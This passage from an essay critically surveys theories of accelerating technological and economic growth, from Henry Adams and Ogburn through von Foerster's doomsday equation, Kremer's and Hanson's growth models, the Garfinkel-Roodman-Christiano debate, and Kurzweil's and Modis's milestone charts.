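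Adams described part of the essay as guessing for amusement, and his brother Brooks recalled that he loved paradox but insisted that he was intensely serious about this philosophy. Either way, his evidence could not establish a law. He had only one dated interval, the 300 years of the Mechanical Phase, and a single interval can fit any rule. He calculated the 90,000 years from his formula, and his only check on that figure was a remark that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the beginning of thought.

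Two intervals would not have been enough to establish Adams's rule, even if the 90,000 years had been measured independently. The Mechanical Phase is one three-hundredth as long as the Religious Phase, so a constant ratio fits them as well as a square root does. A constant ratio would have made the Electric Phase last one year. The failure of Adams's prediction for 1921 therefore counts against his choice of boundaries, unit and formula. It doesn't show that technology had stopped speeding up, because the rule included no measurement of technology.

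### Ogburn and the growing stock

Adams attributed the acceleration of progress to nature's ever stronger attraction on the mind, but this was still a metaphor. In 1922 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn proposed a mechanism, based on his observation that most inventions consist largely of older ones. The telegraph, for example, used electricity, coils, batteries and circuits that were already familiar, and even its code had predecessors in the alphabet and signalling. No one in the last ice age could have invented the streetcar, however clever they were. A larger stock of existing inventions gives inventors more to work with, so it should yield more new ones.

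The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* summarizes the result as a tendency to exponential growth, because the number of possible combinations rises with the stock of inventions. But this mechanism doesn't quite determine the growth curve. If the number of new inventions is proportional to the stock, growth is exponential. But ten elements form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the stock more than quadruples the pairs. If inventors turned a fixed share of all pairs into inventions, growth would be hyperbolic. Growth would be exponential only if the share of pairs that lead to inventions fell as the stock grew.

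Ogburn used compound interest only as a comparison, and listed several ways inventions differ from money. Societies forget some inventions. Some inventions matter far more than others. Steam power, for example, mattered far more than the later steam turbine. Religious or social hostility can also hold inventors back. Ogburn expected growth in jumps, with a fundamental invention setting off many changes after a quiet period. He warned that a formula fitted to the past might fail in the future, though he expected much faster social change.

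Ogburn's argument bears on whether intelligence belongs in the series of tools. He pointed out that skeletons from about 25,000 years ago closely resemble those of modern people, and that nobody had proved any biological evolution in humans since. If native ability had stayed the same, the growing stock of inventions could account for the acceleration by itself. He agreed that an improvement in inherent mental ability would also produce more inventions, but his mechanism leaves open what would happen if intelligence changed.

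### Inventions that several people made

Ogburn's best evidence was a list he published with Dorothy Thomas in 1922 of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made, or claimed to have made, independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus. Four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Scheele and Priestley are both credited with discovering oxygen in 1774, and the dispute between Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray over the telephone came down to a few hours. If Bell had never been born, someone else would probably have invented a telephone soon afterwards.

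Some cases are weaker. The list credits a principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries later. It names nine claimants for the telescope, whose claims were still in dispute. Ogburn and Thomas acknowledged such problems and left out the circulation of the blood because the two candidates had contributed such different things. They also did not count inventions made only once. Ogburn argued that these prove little, since nobody needs to reinvent what is already widely known.

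Duplicates may also be weaker evidence of inevitability than the list suggests. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, later compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people each picking at random from a tree with a thousand apples. By chance alone, about 264 apples would be picked by more than one person. He found that the proportions of double, triple and quadruple picks were close to those in the sociologist Robert Merton's count of real discoveries. The comparison still requires a tree with ripe apples, so it supports Ogburn's view that the existing stock of inventions limits what people can discover. But a list of duplicates contains no growth rate, so it doesn't support the other half of his mechanism, that a larger stock speeds up invention.

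### Cultural lag

Ogburn is best known for cultural lag, the delay between a change in technology and the change in laws or customs that adapts society to it. His most detailed example was compensation for workers injured in American industry. Under the old common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and usually lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident. These rules had been tolerable when workshops were small and tools were simple.

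To estimate when the country came to need workers' compensation laws, Ogburn applied a death rate of one per thousand men a year, calculated from 1913 figures, to the 3.5 million men in industry, trade and transport in 1870. This gave about 3,500 deaths a year. He concluded that the need had arisen by some time between 1850 and 1870. Most of the industrial states had such laws by about 1915, so the lag was roughly half a century.

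The end of the lag is well documented, because the laws have dates, but its beginning depends on Ogburn's judgement of when the laws should have come. Germany and Austria passed theirs in the 1880s, which suggests that politics had much to do with the length of the delay. In his 1924 critique *Social Change*, the psychologist Floyd Allport found the discussion of lag convincing but objected that Ogburn treated culture as something separate from human action. The objection has some force here, because it was legislators, not "culture", who failed to act in 1870, and judges had given employers new defences. Cultural lag is a useful idea about the effects of fast technological change, but one measured delay can't show that the change was getting faster.

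### Mumford's eras of power

Lewis Mumford returned to named eras, but he defined them by more than a cutting edge. He took two of his three phases from the Scottish planner Patrick Geddes, who had modelled them on the archaeologists' Old and New Stone Ages, and put an earlier one in front. In passages reprinted in *Lewis Mumford on the Evolution of Technology*, he joined each phase to a source of power and characteristic materials:

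| Phase | Power | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Eotechnic, roughly 1000–1750 | Water (and wind) | Wood |
| Paleotechnic | Coal | Iron |
| Neotechnic | Electricity | Alloys |

Mumford called the phases "over-lapping and interpenetrating", and his evidence supports this. The eotechnic phase peaked in the seventeenth century, but in America it came to fruition only around 1850. Water powered the great expansion of the textile industry in the eighteenth century before steam did, and by the middle of the nineteenth some water turbines produced 500 horsepower. Mumford thought the industrial revolution would have gone on steadily even if nobody had dug any coal in England. A reviewer in the Virginia Quarterly Review agreed that the phases had no clear boundaries and that development wasn't smooth.

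If coal wasn't necessary, naming a phase after coal and iron doesn't explain why industry grew. Mumford (1934), in *Technics and Civilization*, looked for the cause in habits instead. Medieval monasteries kept a strict daily routine, towns adopted it along with mechanical clocks, and people became used to measuring and saving time long before factories required it. He therefore called the clock, rather than the steam engine, the key machine of the industrial age. Mumford offered a mechanism for the rise of machinery in western Europe, with many dated examples, but no rule for how long an era lasts.

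The Victorian Web gives about 1660, 1860 and 1960 as representative dates for Mumford's three phases. These are round dates from within each phase, and using them as boundaries to derive a law of acceleration would repeat Adams's mistake. The gaps are 200 and 100 years, so if they kept halving, the eras would run out in 2060. The same list gives a Newcomen steam engine as the typical power unit of 1860, although Thomas Newcomen built his first in 1712, well inside Mumford's age of water and wood.

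### White's law of energy

For the anthropologist Leslie White, energy was the cause of the whole process. *Culture and Energy Usage* names the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe as a forerunner but credits White with the first full theory. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, quotes White's statement of 1949 that energy is "primary and basic" and that tools merely serve it. White summed this up in a formula, which Wikipedia's *White's law* gives as

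$$C = ET$$

where $E$ is the energy a society uses per person per year, $T$ is the efficiency of the technology that uses it, and $C$ is the degree of cultural development. Doubling both energy and efficiency would therefore quadruple $C$. White distinguished five stages by the source of energy: human muscle, domesticated animals, plants, fossil fuels and nuclear power.

Energy and efficiency can both be measured, but White had no separate measure of cultural development to compare with their product, so $C = ET$ works as a definition and can't be wrong. The formula also has no time variable, so it gives the level of development but not how fast it changes. White added that more energy leads to better tools. If better tools then bring in more energy, growth can continue, but its speed depends on the strength of each effect, which the formula leaves out.

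Marshall Sahlins, once a student of White's, objected that the theory failed at its first big step. In a recollection that the blogger CB (2026) quotes, Sahlins argued that energy per person was the same in the Neolithic as in the Old Stone Age, because the human body was still the main source of mechanical power. CB suggests counting total energy instead, which did rise, since farming supported many more people. But a large, poor country would then rank above a small, rich one, and for most of history the law would measure little more than population size.

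### Price's ceiling

Price had the best data of this group. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he counted the scientific journals founded since the first appeared in 1665. There were about 10 by 1750, 100 by 1800, 1,000 by 1850 and 10,000 by 1900, a tenfold increase every fifty years, or a doubling about every fifteen. Many of these journals had closed, so the count exaggerates how many were in print. Still, a steady rate over a century and a half is much better evidence than Adams's single interval.

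The same growth explains why most of the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. If their number doubles every fifteen years and a career lasts forty-five, three doublings fit into one career, and seven out of every eight scientists in history are still at work. Price pointed out that this would have been just as true in earlier centuries. As in Roser's timeline, this crowding towards the present can happen without any rise in the percentage growth rate.

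Price also saw that the growth had to end. Another hundredfold increase would have required about two scientists for every person, so he expected a logistic curve, with growth slowing towards a ceiling within a century. Three years earlier, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had instead extrapolated their population curve to infinity. Adams, too, had thought it out of date to expect a stationary period, as was common in John Stuart Mill's time.

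The argument for a ceiling is strong because it relies only on a count of people. It doesn't show how high the ceiling is or when growth will slow, and neither can be worked out from early data on a logistic curve. The ceiling applies to the number of scientists rather than the number of discoveries, and only while research needs human researchers.

### Toffler's 800 lifetimes

Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, gave the acceleration its most popular image in *Future Shock* (1970). He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent 650 of them in caves. Only in the last 70 could people use writing to communicate effectively from one lifetime to the next, and only in the last six did large numbers of people see print. The electric motor appeared within the last two, and most of the goods in daily use in 1970 were developed during the 800th.

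Toffler's image of 800 lifetimes is effective because a lifetime is easier to grasp than a thousand years, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later based a countdown on lifetimes too. But the image is weak evidence of acceleration. If Toffler had started from the oldest stone tools, 3.3 million years ago, he would have counted about 53,000 lifetimes. He also chose the events himself, and the last of them, most of the goods in daily use, is not a single invention like the motor. A writer in 1870 could have ended a similar list with railways, photography and the telegraph.

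Toffler included some measurements, such as the highest speed at which people could travel. Camel caravans travelled at 8 miles an hour in 6000 BC, and steam locomotives reached 100 in the 1880s. Aircraft reached 400 in 1938 and twice that about twenty years later, and by the 1960s astronauts were orbiting at 18,000. On a graph, he wrote, the line for the latest generation would leap off the page. But in May 1969, the year before the book came out, the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at about 24,800 miles an hour, and nobody travelled faster for more than fifty years.

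## Population and output: smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Most of the laws in the previous section lacked a growth rate measured over a long enough time. World population has one, because scholars have estimated it for dates thousands of years apart. Since 1960, researchers have used these estimates, and estimates of world output derived from them, to support two different histories. In one, growth sped up continuously along a single curve, while in the other, the growth rate stayed roughly constant for very long periods, apart from two or three jumps. Both fit much of the same data but lead to different forecasts.

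### The formula for 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it did with the sheep in Tasmania. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate. They cooperate against nature, so a larger population may grow faster than a small one. To test this, the three fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards:

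$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost a standard hyperbola, with an end date of 2026.87. The typical error was about 7 percent, which is small for a formula that covers nearly two thousand years.

The formula gives these values for later dates:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
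|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades there were slightly more people than the formula predicted. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dated the first signs of the formula's failure to around 1993. Meanwhile's *Globe*, a site that republishes World Bank data, gives a population of 8.22 billion for 2025 and growth of 0.9 percent a year. At that rate there were about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026.

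The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*), and by the late 1970s it was below the formula's rate. The totals still looked right for about fifteen years because population had started that period above the formula's curve. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether a hyperbola still holds, since a break appears there long before it appears in the total.

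Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the evidence of their times. Charlemagne would have been right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Von Foerster's group put its own margin at about ten years. These margins measure only how precisely the data locate the end of the curve. They don't account for the possibility that population would stop following the curve, as it later did.

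Demographers objected to the paper because a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, according to a *Science* news report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Harold Dorn, a public health expert, expected the forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The pregnancy objection was correct and ruled out an infinite population, but Dorn's forecast was less accurate than the formula for the next thirty years.

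Von Foerster and his co-authors probably didn't expect the population to become infinite either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was his birthday and the estimate had a margin of five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The economist Javier Birchenall made a similar criticism, and Rocha (2026) replies in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and looked forward to some control on population. The last section of von Foerster's paper supports Rocha, since it called for a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to just above two children, close to today's world average. But von Foerster and his co-authors thought this would be extraordinarily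 difficult, and in most countries birth rates fell without any such scheme.

### Kremer's loop from people to ideas and back

Von Foerster's group had only a loose idea of why more people should mean faster growth. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied a proper three-part mechanism in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990".

Output depends on technology $A$ and population $N$, while the amount of land is fixed:

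$$Y = AN^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles the food. Income per person, $Y/N = AN^{\alpha - 1}$, therefore falls as population grows unless technology improves.

Population then adjusts to the food supply, as Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. If income is above the subsistence level $\bar{y}$, more children survive, and population grows until income is back at $\bar{y}$. This gives

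$$N = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is one half, for example, a 10 percent improvement in technology eventually leads to 21 percent more people, who are no richer than before.

Finally, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. A field feeds only so many people, but any number of farmers can copy a better plough. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of potential inventors:

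$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = gN$$

where $g$ is the average inventiveness of one person. Putting the three parts together gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}N$$

which is hyperbolic growth. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. Ogburn had explained acceleration by the growing stock of inventions. Kremer's basic model explains it by the growing number of inventors, each no cleverer than before.

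Kremer tested this by comparing the population at various dates since one million BC with the growth rate in the period that followed. With population in billions and growth in percent a year, the best straight line was

$$\text{growth} = -0.0023 + 0.524N$$

Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual population growth, and the fitted line accounted for 92 percent of the variation. For the 2025 population of 8.22 billion, the line gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, nearly five times the actual rate. Kremer knew about the slowdown and addressed it in a fuller version of the model. In that version, population responds to income as Malthus thought while people are poor, but above a certain income they have fewer children. More food then no longer increases the population, though a larger population can still produce more ideas.

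Kremer also tested the model without fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If the model is right, the larger regions should have advanced faster, because they started with more people and so more inventors. Around 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the people had died out thousands of years earlier. Estimates for Tasmania, which had also lost some of its tools, range from 0.018 to 0.074, so it may have been either more or less crowded than Australia.

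The ranking matches the model's prediction, apart from the doubt about Tasmania. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia had more animals and plants that people could domesticate, and much of Australia is desert. The comparison is reasonable evidence that more people produce more technology. It can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, since a larger region could also have reached each jump sooner.

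### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thought that a single accelerating curve was the wrong shape. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided economic history into growth modes, which are long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. He used output rather than population, since in the last century wealth has grown faster than the number of people. His preferred model has three modes:

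| Growth mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 doublings |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 doublings |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 doublings |

Output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Within each of these three modes of growth, the percentage growth rate did not increase.

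The simplest way to combine such modes is to add them together. A small farming sector grows alongside a large hunting sector, has almost no effect on the total at first, and eventually makes up most of it. Hanson tried this and needed four terms, including a puzzling one that doubled every 58 years between farming and industry. Its main purpose seemed to be to smooth the Industrial Revolution. He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly stand in for each other:

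$$C(x,y,a) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the old and new modes, and $a$ sets how sharp the transition is. At $a = 1$ the formula is an ordinary sum. For very large $a$ the economy switches at once to whichever mode is larger, and as $a$ approaches zero the transition becomes extremely gradual. The best fit for the move from hunting to farming was $a = 2.4$, a sharp change, which Hanson explains by competition between the two for land and labour. For the move from farming to industry it was 0.094, a much more gradual change. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm equipment.

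With $a$ that low, the modes are hard to interpret as parts of the economy. Two modes of equal size combine into a total about 1,600 times as large as either. This also explains the odd date of 2020 for the start of industry, two centuries after industry began to shape the world economy. Hanson suggests that the new mode may really be the spread of scientific knowledge. He notes that the journals Price counted were already multiplying at their modern pace around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double.

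The three-mode model had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The smaller error is not decisive, because the three-mode model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. The eight are a starting size and a growth rate for each of the three exponentials, and a value of $a$ for each of the two transitions. A hyperbola also has to keep accelerating into the late twentieth century, when actual growth slowed.

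Hanson estimated that if the economy changed mode again, and growth sped up by as much as in one of the previous changes, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimate is precise because it is based on only three earlier accelerations. One of those is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, which isn't a change from one rate of economic growth to another.

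The timing is less precise. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson published the revised version in 2000. His simpler model, with four added exponentials, gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if the growth of brains counts as a precedent. In the preferred model, the farming and industrial terms are equal in 2020, so total output should have grown that year at the average of their two rates, about 5.5 percent. In the decade before the pandemic, the world economy grew by about 3 percent a year. This mismatch counts against the model's account of industry, and against using its 6.3-year doubling time as the starting point for the next jump, but it doesn't refute the idea of growth modes.

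### Roodman's random history

In 2020 David Roodman, a senior adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, went back to the single curve and added chance. His paper, "Modeling the Human Trajectory", covers world output since 10,000 BC. On average, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy $Y$:

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^{B}$$

where $s$ is a constant. If $B = 0$, growth is exponential, and if $B = 1$, it is the hyperbola of von Foerster and Kremer. Roodman's estimate was about 0.55. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by nearly half, and the next doubling takes about 68 percent as long.

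Random shocks, such as plagues and good harvests, push the economy above or below this path. Kremer's regression treated the shocks in each period as independent, but in Roodman's model their effects last, because a lucky century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster. From any starting date, the model gives a range of possible futures and their probabilities. Roodman could therefore estimate how unusual an event such as the Industrial Revolution was, instead of judging by eye whether a curve fitted well.

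When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10 percent chance of output as high as the actual figure for 1820. Early industrial growth was therefore faster than smooth acceleration would typically produce, though chance could still explain it. Roodman took this as a reason to think that growth may speed up in episodes.

The model, fitted to the whole period up to 2019, gave even odds that output would reach infinity by 2047. Recent growth has been too slow to fit this well. Without the random shocks, a curve with $B = 0.55$ that reaches infinity in 2047 would have needed growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from 3 percent, the same curve would not reach infinity until around 2080, about sixty years later. Even 3 percent is generous, because the growth rate had fallen from around 5 percent in the 1960s, although the rule required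 it to rise.

Roodman read the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run and might shoot up, crash or follow some more complicated path, not as a forecast of infinite output. This reading is sensible for a model with a positive $B$, but it makes the model much harder to test, since almost any large change would be consistent with it.

### What the early figures are worth

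All these models depend on population estimates for times before anyone took a census. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020) that many of the early figures are little better than guesses. Published estimates run from 1 million to 10 million people for 10,000 BC and from 170 million to 400 million for AD 1. These ranges imply that population doubled on average every 1,200 to 2,400 years between those dates. Hanson's average error of 1.7 percent is therefore far smaller than the uncertainty in the figures it was calculated from.

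Hanson's series has only two population estimates before 10,000 BC: ten thousand people at 2 million BC and half a million at 750,000 BC. The second originally described the whole period between 1 million and 500,000 BC, and Hanson placed it in the middle. The doubling time of 224,000 years is based almost entirely on these two estimates and the one for 10,000 BC. The two early estimates come from genetic and other indirect evidence that couldn't rule out exponential growth but fell far short of showing it.

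Output estimates have the same problem as population estimates. The economic historian Brad De Long, who compiled most of Hanson's series, had no measurements of ancient incomes, so he estimated income per person from the rate of population growth. If a population estimate is wrong, the income estimate is wrong too.

Garfinkel's other objection concerns Kremer's regression. Nearly all the variation in growth that the line explains comes from the last few centuries, when both population and its growth rate were much higher than ever before. The line could fit very well even if the rule had never worked for ancient populations. Kremer's own figures for earlier periods, most of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, show how poorly it works there:

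| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year | Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 million | 0.18% | 0.22% |
| 1700–1900 | 610 million | 0.49% | 0.32% |

Between the first two periods the population more than tripled, but growth slowed to about a third of its earlier rate. On a graph that runs up to 2 percent a year, errors of a tenth of a percentage point are almost invisible, but they are as large as the growth rate of the ancient world.

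Garfinkel concludes from figures like these that one big change around the Industrial Revolution fits about as well as continuous acceleration. He thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is that growth in each era was irregular but stayed below some rough maximum, and he doesn't insist that growth before the Industrial Revolution was exponential. Yakovenko's more recent population curves also break around then, but growth was already speeding up long before, so they don't support a single jump from a steady rate.

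Archaeology may eventually provide better numbers. More people leave more charcoal and bones, so the number of radiocarbon dates from each century gives a rough idea of how population changed. In 2016 the astronomer Jabran Zahid and the archaeologists Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly used this method and found long-run growth of about 0.04 percent a year, a doubling every 1,700 years, for both foragers and early farming societies. If forager populations could grow that fast for thousands of years, hunting itself can't explain why population took 224,000 years to double. The slow average may instead reflect long periods of growth followed by crashes, or changing climates and human evolution.

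The radiocarbon method also has weaknesses. Old charcoal is more likely to have decayed, which exaggerates growth unless researchers correct for it, and archaeologists have dated far more sites in some regions than in others. Other radiocarbon studies collected by Garfinkel suggest that farming brought a distinct acceleration in several regions. This supports an early jump, but the timing varied by region, so the world total could still have risen smoothly.

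### How much simplicity should count

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the smooth curve in a long exchange with Garfinkel. He agreed that the data might not be good enough to show whether growth had sped up before the Industrial Revolution. But he thought Garfinkel had given too little weight to simplicity, because a model with more adjustable numbers can fit more histories, whether or not it is true.

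Suppose, for example, that each adjustable number has ten plausible values. A hyperbola with two adjustable numbers then has 100 versions, and Hanson's model, with eight, has 100 million. If the two models are considered equally likely at the outset and each model's probability is divided evenly among its versions, each version of Hanson's model starts out a million times less likely than each version of the hyperbola. If only one version of each model fits the data, Hanson's version has to make the data a million times more probable than the hyperbola does for the two models to end up equally likely.

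Eight independent observations could outweigh a factor of a million if errors are typically 10 percent under one model and 1.7 percent under the other, because each would favour the second model by a factor of about six. Hanson had 54 observations, but they were far from independent. Historians often fill gaps by assuming steady growth between better-known dates, and Hanson found errors that rose and fell over 500 to 1,500 years. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to choose a model by its average error, but it can't settle which model is better until someone works out how much independent information the estimates contain.

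Others in the discussion replied that jumps are more plausible if history shows specific causes for them, such as the domestication of plants. Such causes give a reason to use a model with separate modes beyond its flexibility in fitting a curve. Christiano accepted this for the start of farming. Food that people grow can increase much faster than food they find, and once it makes up most of the total food supply, the total grows faster. For the Industrial Revolution, he thought there were too many competing explanations for any of them to count as strong evidence.

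Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong version of the smooth curve. Garfinkel mostly asked whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means $B = 1$. But output reaches infinity in finite time for any $B$ above zero if the same rule keeps holding, so evidence against $B = 1$ does not rule out a singularity. If the first doubling takes 100 years, output becomes infinite after 200 years when $B = 1$, after about 315 when $B = 0.55$ and after nearly 1,500 when $B = 0.1$.

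Roodman's mathematics is right, but a positive estimate of $B$ is weaker evidence for the smooth curve than it may seem. Suppose growth had been 0.1 percent a year until 1750 and 3 percent after that. The economy was also larger after 1750, so a single formula fitted to the whole period would give a positive $B$, even though growth never accelerated within either era. The errors would help distinguish a jump from smooth acceleration, because a smooth curve fitted to a jump will be wrong in the same direction for centuries at a time. Roodman rightly insisted that a model should specify what pattern of errors to expect. He also thought Garfinkel was too harsh on Kremer, who had checked his errors for such patterns.

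A history of jumps can also end in a singularity. If each growth mode lasted about nine doublings and the next were 150 times as fast, an economy that doubled every two weeks would within months become one that doubled every two hours, and less than a day later one that doubled every minute. An endless series of such modes would take only a finite time. Hanson thought such a series quite unreasonable, and there have been at most four modes, which is a poor basis for extrapolating to a fifth, let alone to infinitely many.

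Neither kind of extrapolation explains what would make growth speed up again. In Kremer's model, larger harvests used to produce more potential inventors, but this link weakened once richer people began to have fewer children. Societies can still put a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't exceed 100 percent. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion, because it could let an economy turn output into more inventors without waiting for more births. In Kremer's equations, this would restore the link between output and the number of inventors. If the new inventors were also better than people at inventing, it would raise $g$, which Kremer kept constant for the whole million years.

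## Milestone charts and the countdown to a singularity

Estimates of ancient population are rough, but they refer to something a census could have counted. A milestone chart instead measures acceleration by the shrinking gaps between great events that its author has chosen. The best-known ones, by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, run from the formation of the galaxy to the Internet and look like a countdown with only a few decades left.

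### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil included a "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that progress is self-reinforcing because each stage of evolution or technology supplies the methods that create the next. In Kurzweil's account, any single method, such as shrinking transistors, improves exponentially until it runs out of potential, and then another takes over. His law resembles Ogburn's growing stock of inventions, but it begins with the first living cells.

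In the essay, Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000, because he assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade, which gives 20,460 years. If the rate rises continuously instead, the total is about 14,800 years.

The doubling is the weaker part, because it can't extend far into the past. Kurzweil wrote that a major change of method took a century or two in AD 1000 and only a few years by 2001. But if the rate had doubled every decade since 1900, such a change would have taken about a thousand times as long in 1900 as in 2000, or several thousand years. Kurzweil allowed for slower doubling in the past by adding that the acceleration was itself accelerating. In that case, the forecast depends on how long the acceleration keeps increasing.

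His best data were about computers. He plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars could buy on each of 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. The percentage growth rate was rising, so this was acceleration in the stronger sense.

By 2024 Kurzweil had dropped that part of the argument. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), an interview about his new book, he described the same kind of graph as an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant growth rate. His figures were 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion 81 years later, a doubling about every eighteen months. That is remarkably fast, but it is still ordinary exponential growth. The law had also become narrower. A Cato Institute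 review of the 2024 book describes it as the tendency of information technologies to get exponentially better and cheaper. Kurzweil kept his old dates of 2029 for AI that can do anything a human can and 2045 for the singularity.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite, as they do on any exponential curve. The countdown charts have a different shape.

### How the countdown chart works

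In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plotted each milestone's age on the horizontal axis and the time until the next milestone on the vertical axis. On one of his lists, farming began 11,000 years ago and the next milestone, the wheel and writing, came about 6,100 years later, so farming is plotted at 11,000 on the horizontal axis and 6,100 on the vertical. The steam engine, which is 225 years old and came 125 years before the next milestone, appears much lower and closer to the present. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall roughly along a straight line.

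In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, a blogger pointed out that one of these charts stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the month before his post and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend such a chart, because it shows only that change accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis.

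Kurzweil was right, but his reply means we can learn little from the chart. If the wait for the next milestone is always about half the milestone's age, then an event from two weeks ago must have a successor within a week. This would be true in any year, so a chart drawn in 1800 would also have required weekly inventions. Kurzweil's date of 2045 has a separate basis, and his book gives it in a section on the limits of computation, not beside the countdown charts.

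### Modis and the equal milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster in Switzerland, first published the list with farming and the steam engine in 2002. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reprints all 28 milestones and compares his old forecasts with what happened. He drew the milestones from thirteen sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a museum timeline and a private communication from the biochemist Paul Boyer. The list begins with the Big Bang and ends with the Internet and the human genome, which he dates to 1995. Most entries combine several events and use their average date. The entry for 1950, for example, combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik.

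Modis wanted to measure complexity, and he had no direct way to do so. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows. He also assumed that all 28 are equally important, since all are of the highest importance. This gives

$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

where $\Delta C_i$ is the complexity that milestone $i$ adds, $I$ is the importance they all share, and $\Delta T_i$ is the time until the next one. The added complexity is therefore just one divided by the wait. Life had to wait about two billion years for its successor and the cluster of 1950 only 45 years, so on this measure the events around 1950 added more than 40 million times as much complexity as the origin of life. Few biologists would accept that, and nothing in the list supports it apart from the assumption.

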